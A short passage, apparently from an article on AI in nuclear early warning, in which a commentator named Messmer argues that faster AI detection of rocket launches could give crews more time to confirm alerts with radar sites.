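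This would give up some of the speed that makes AI attractive, but perhaps not much. Messmer, despite her doubts about nuclear decisions, thinks AI in early warning could reduce the risk of escalation by giving leaders more time. If a learned model identified a heat source as a rocket motor two minutes sooner, the crew could spend those two minutes calling the radar sites.
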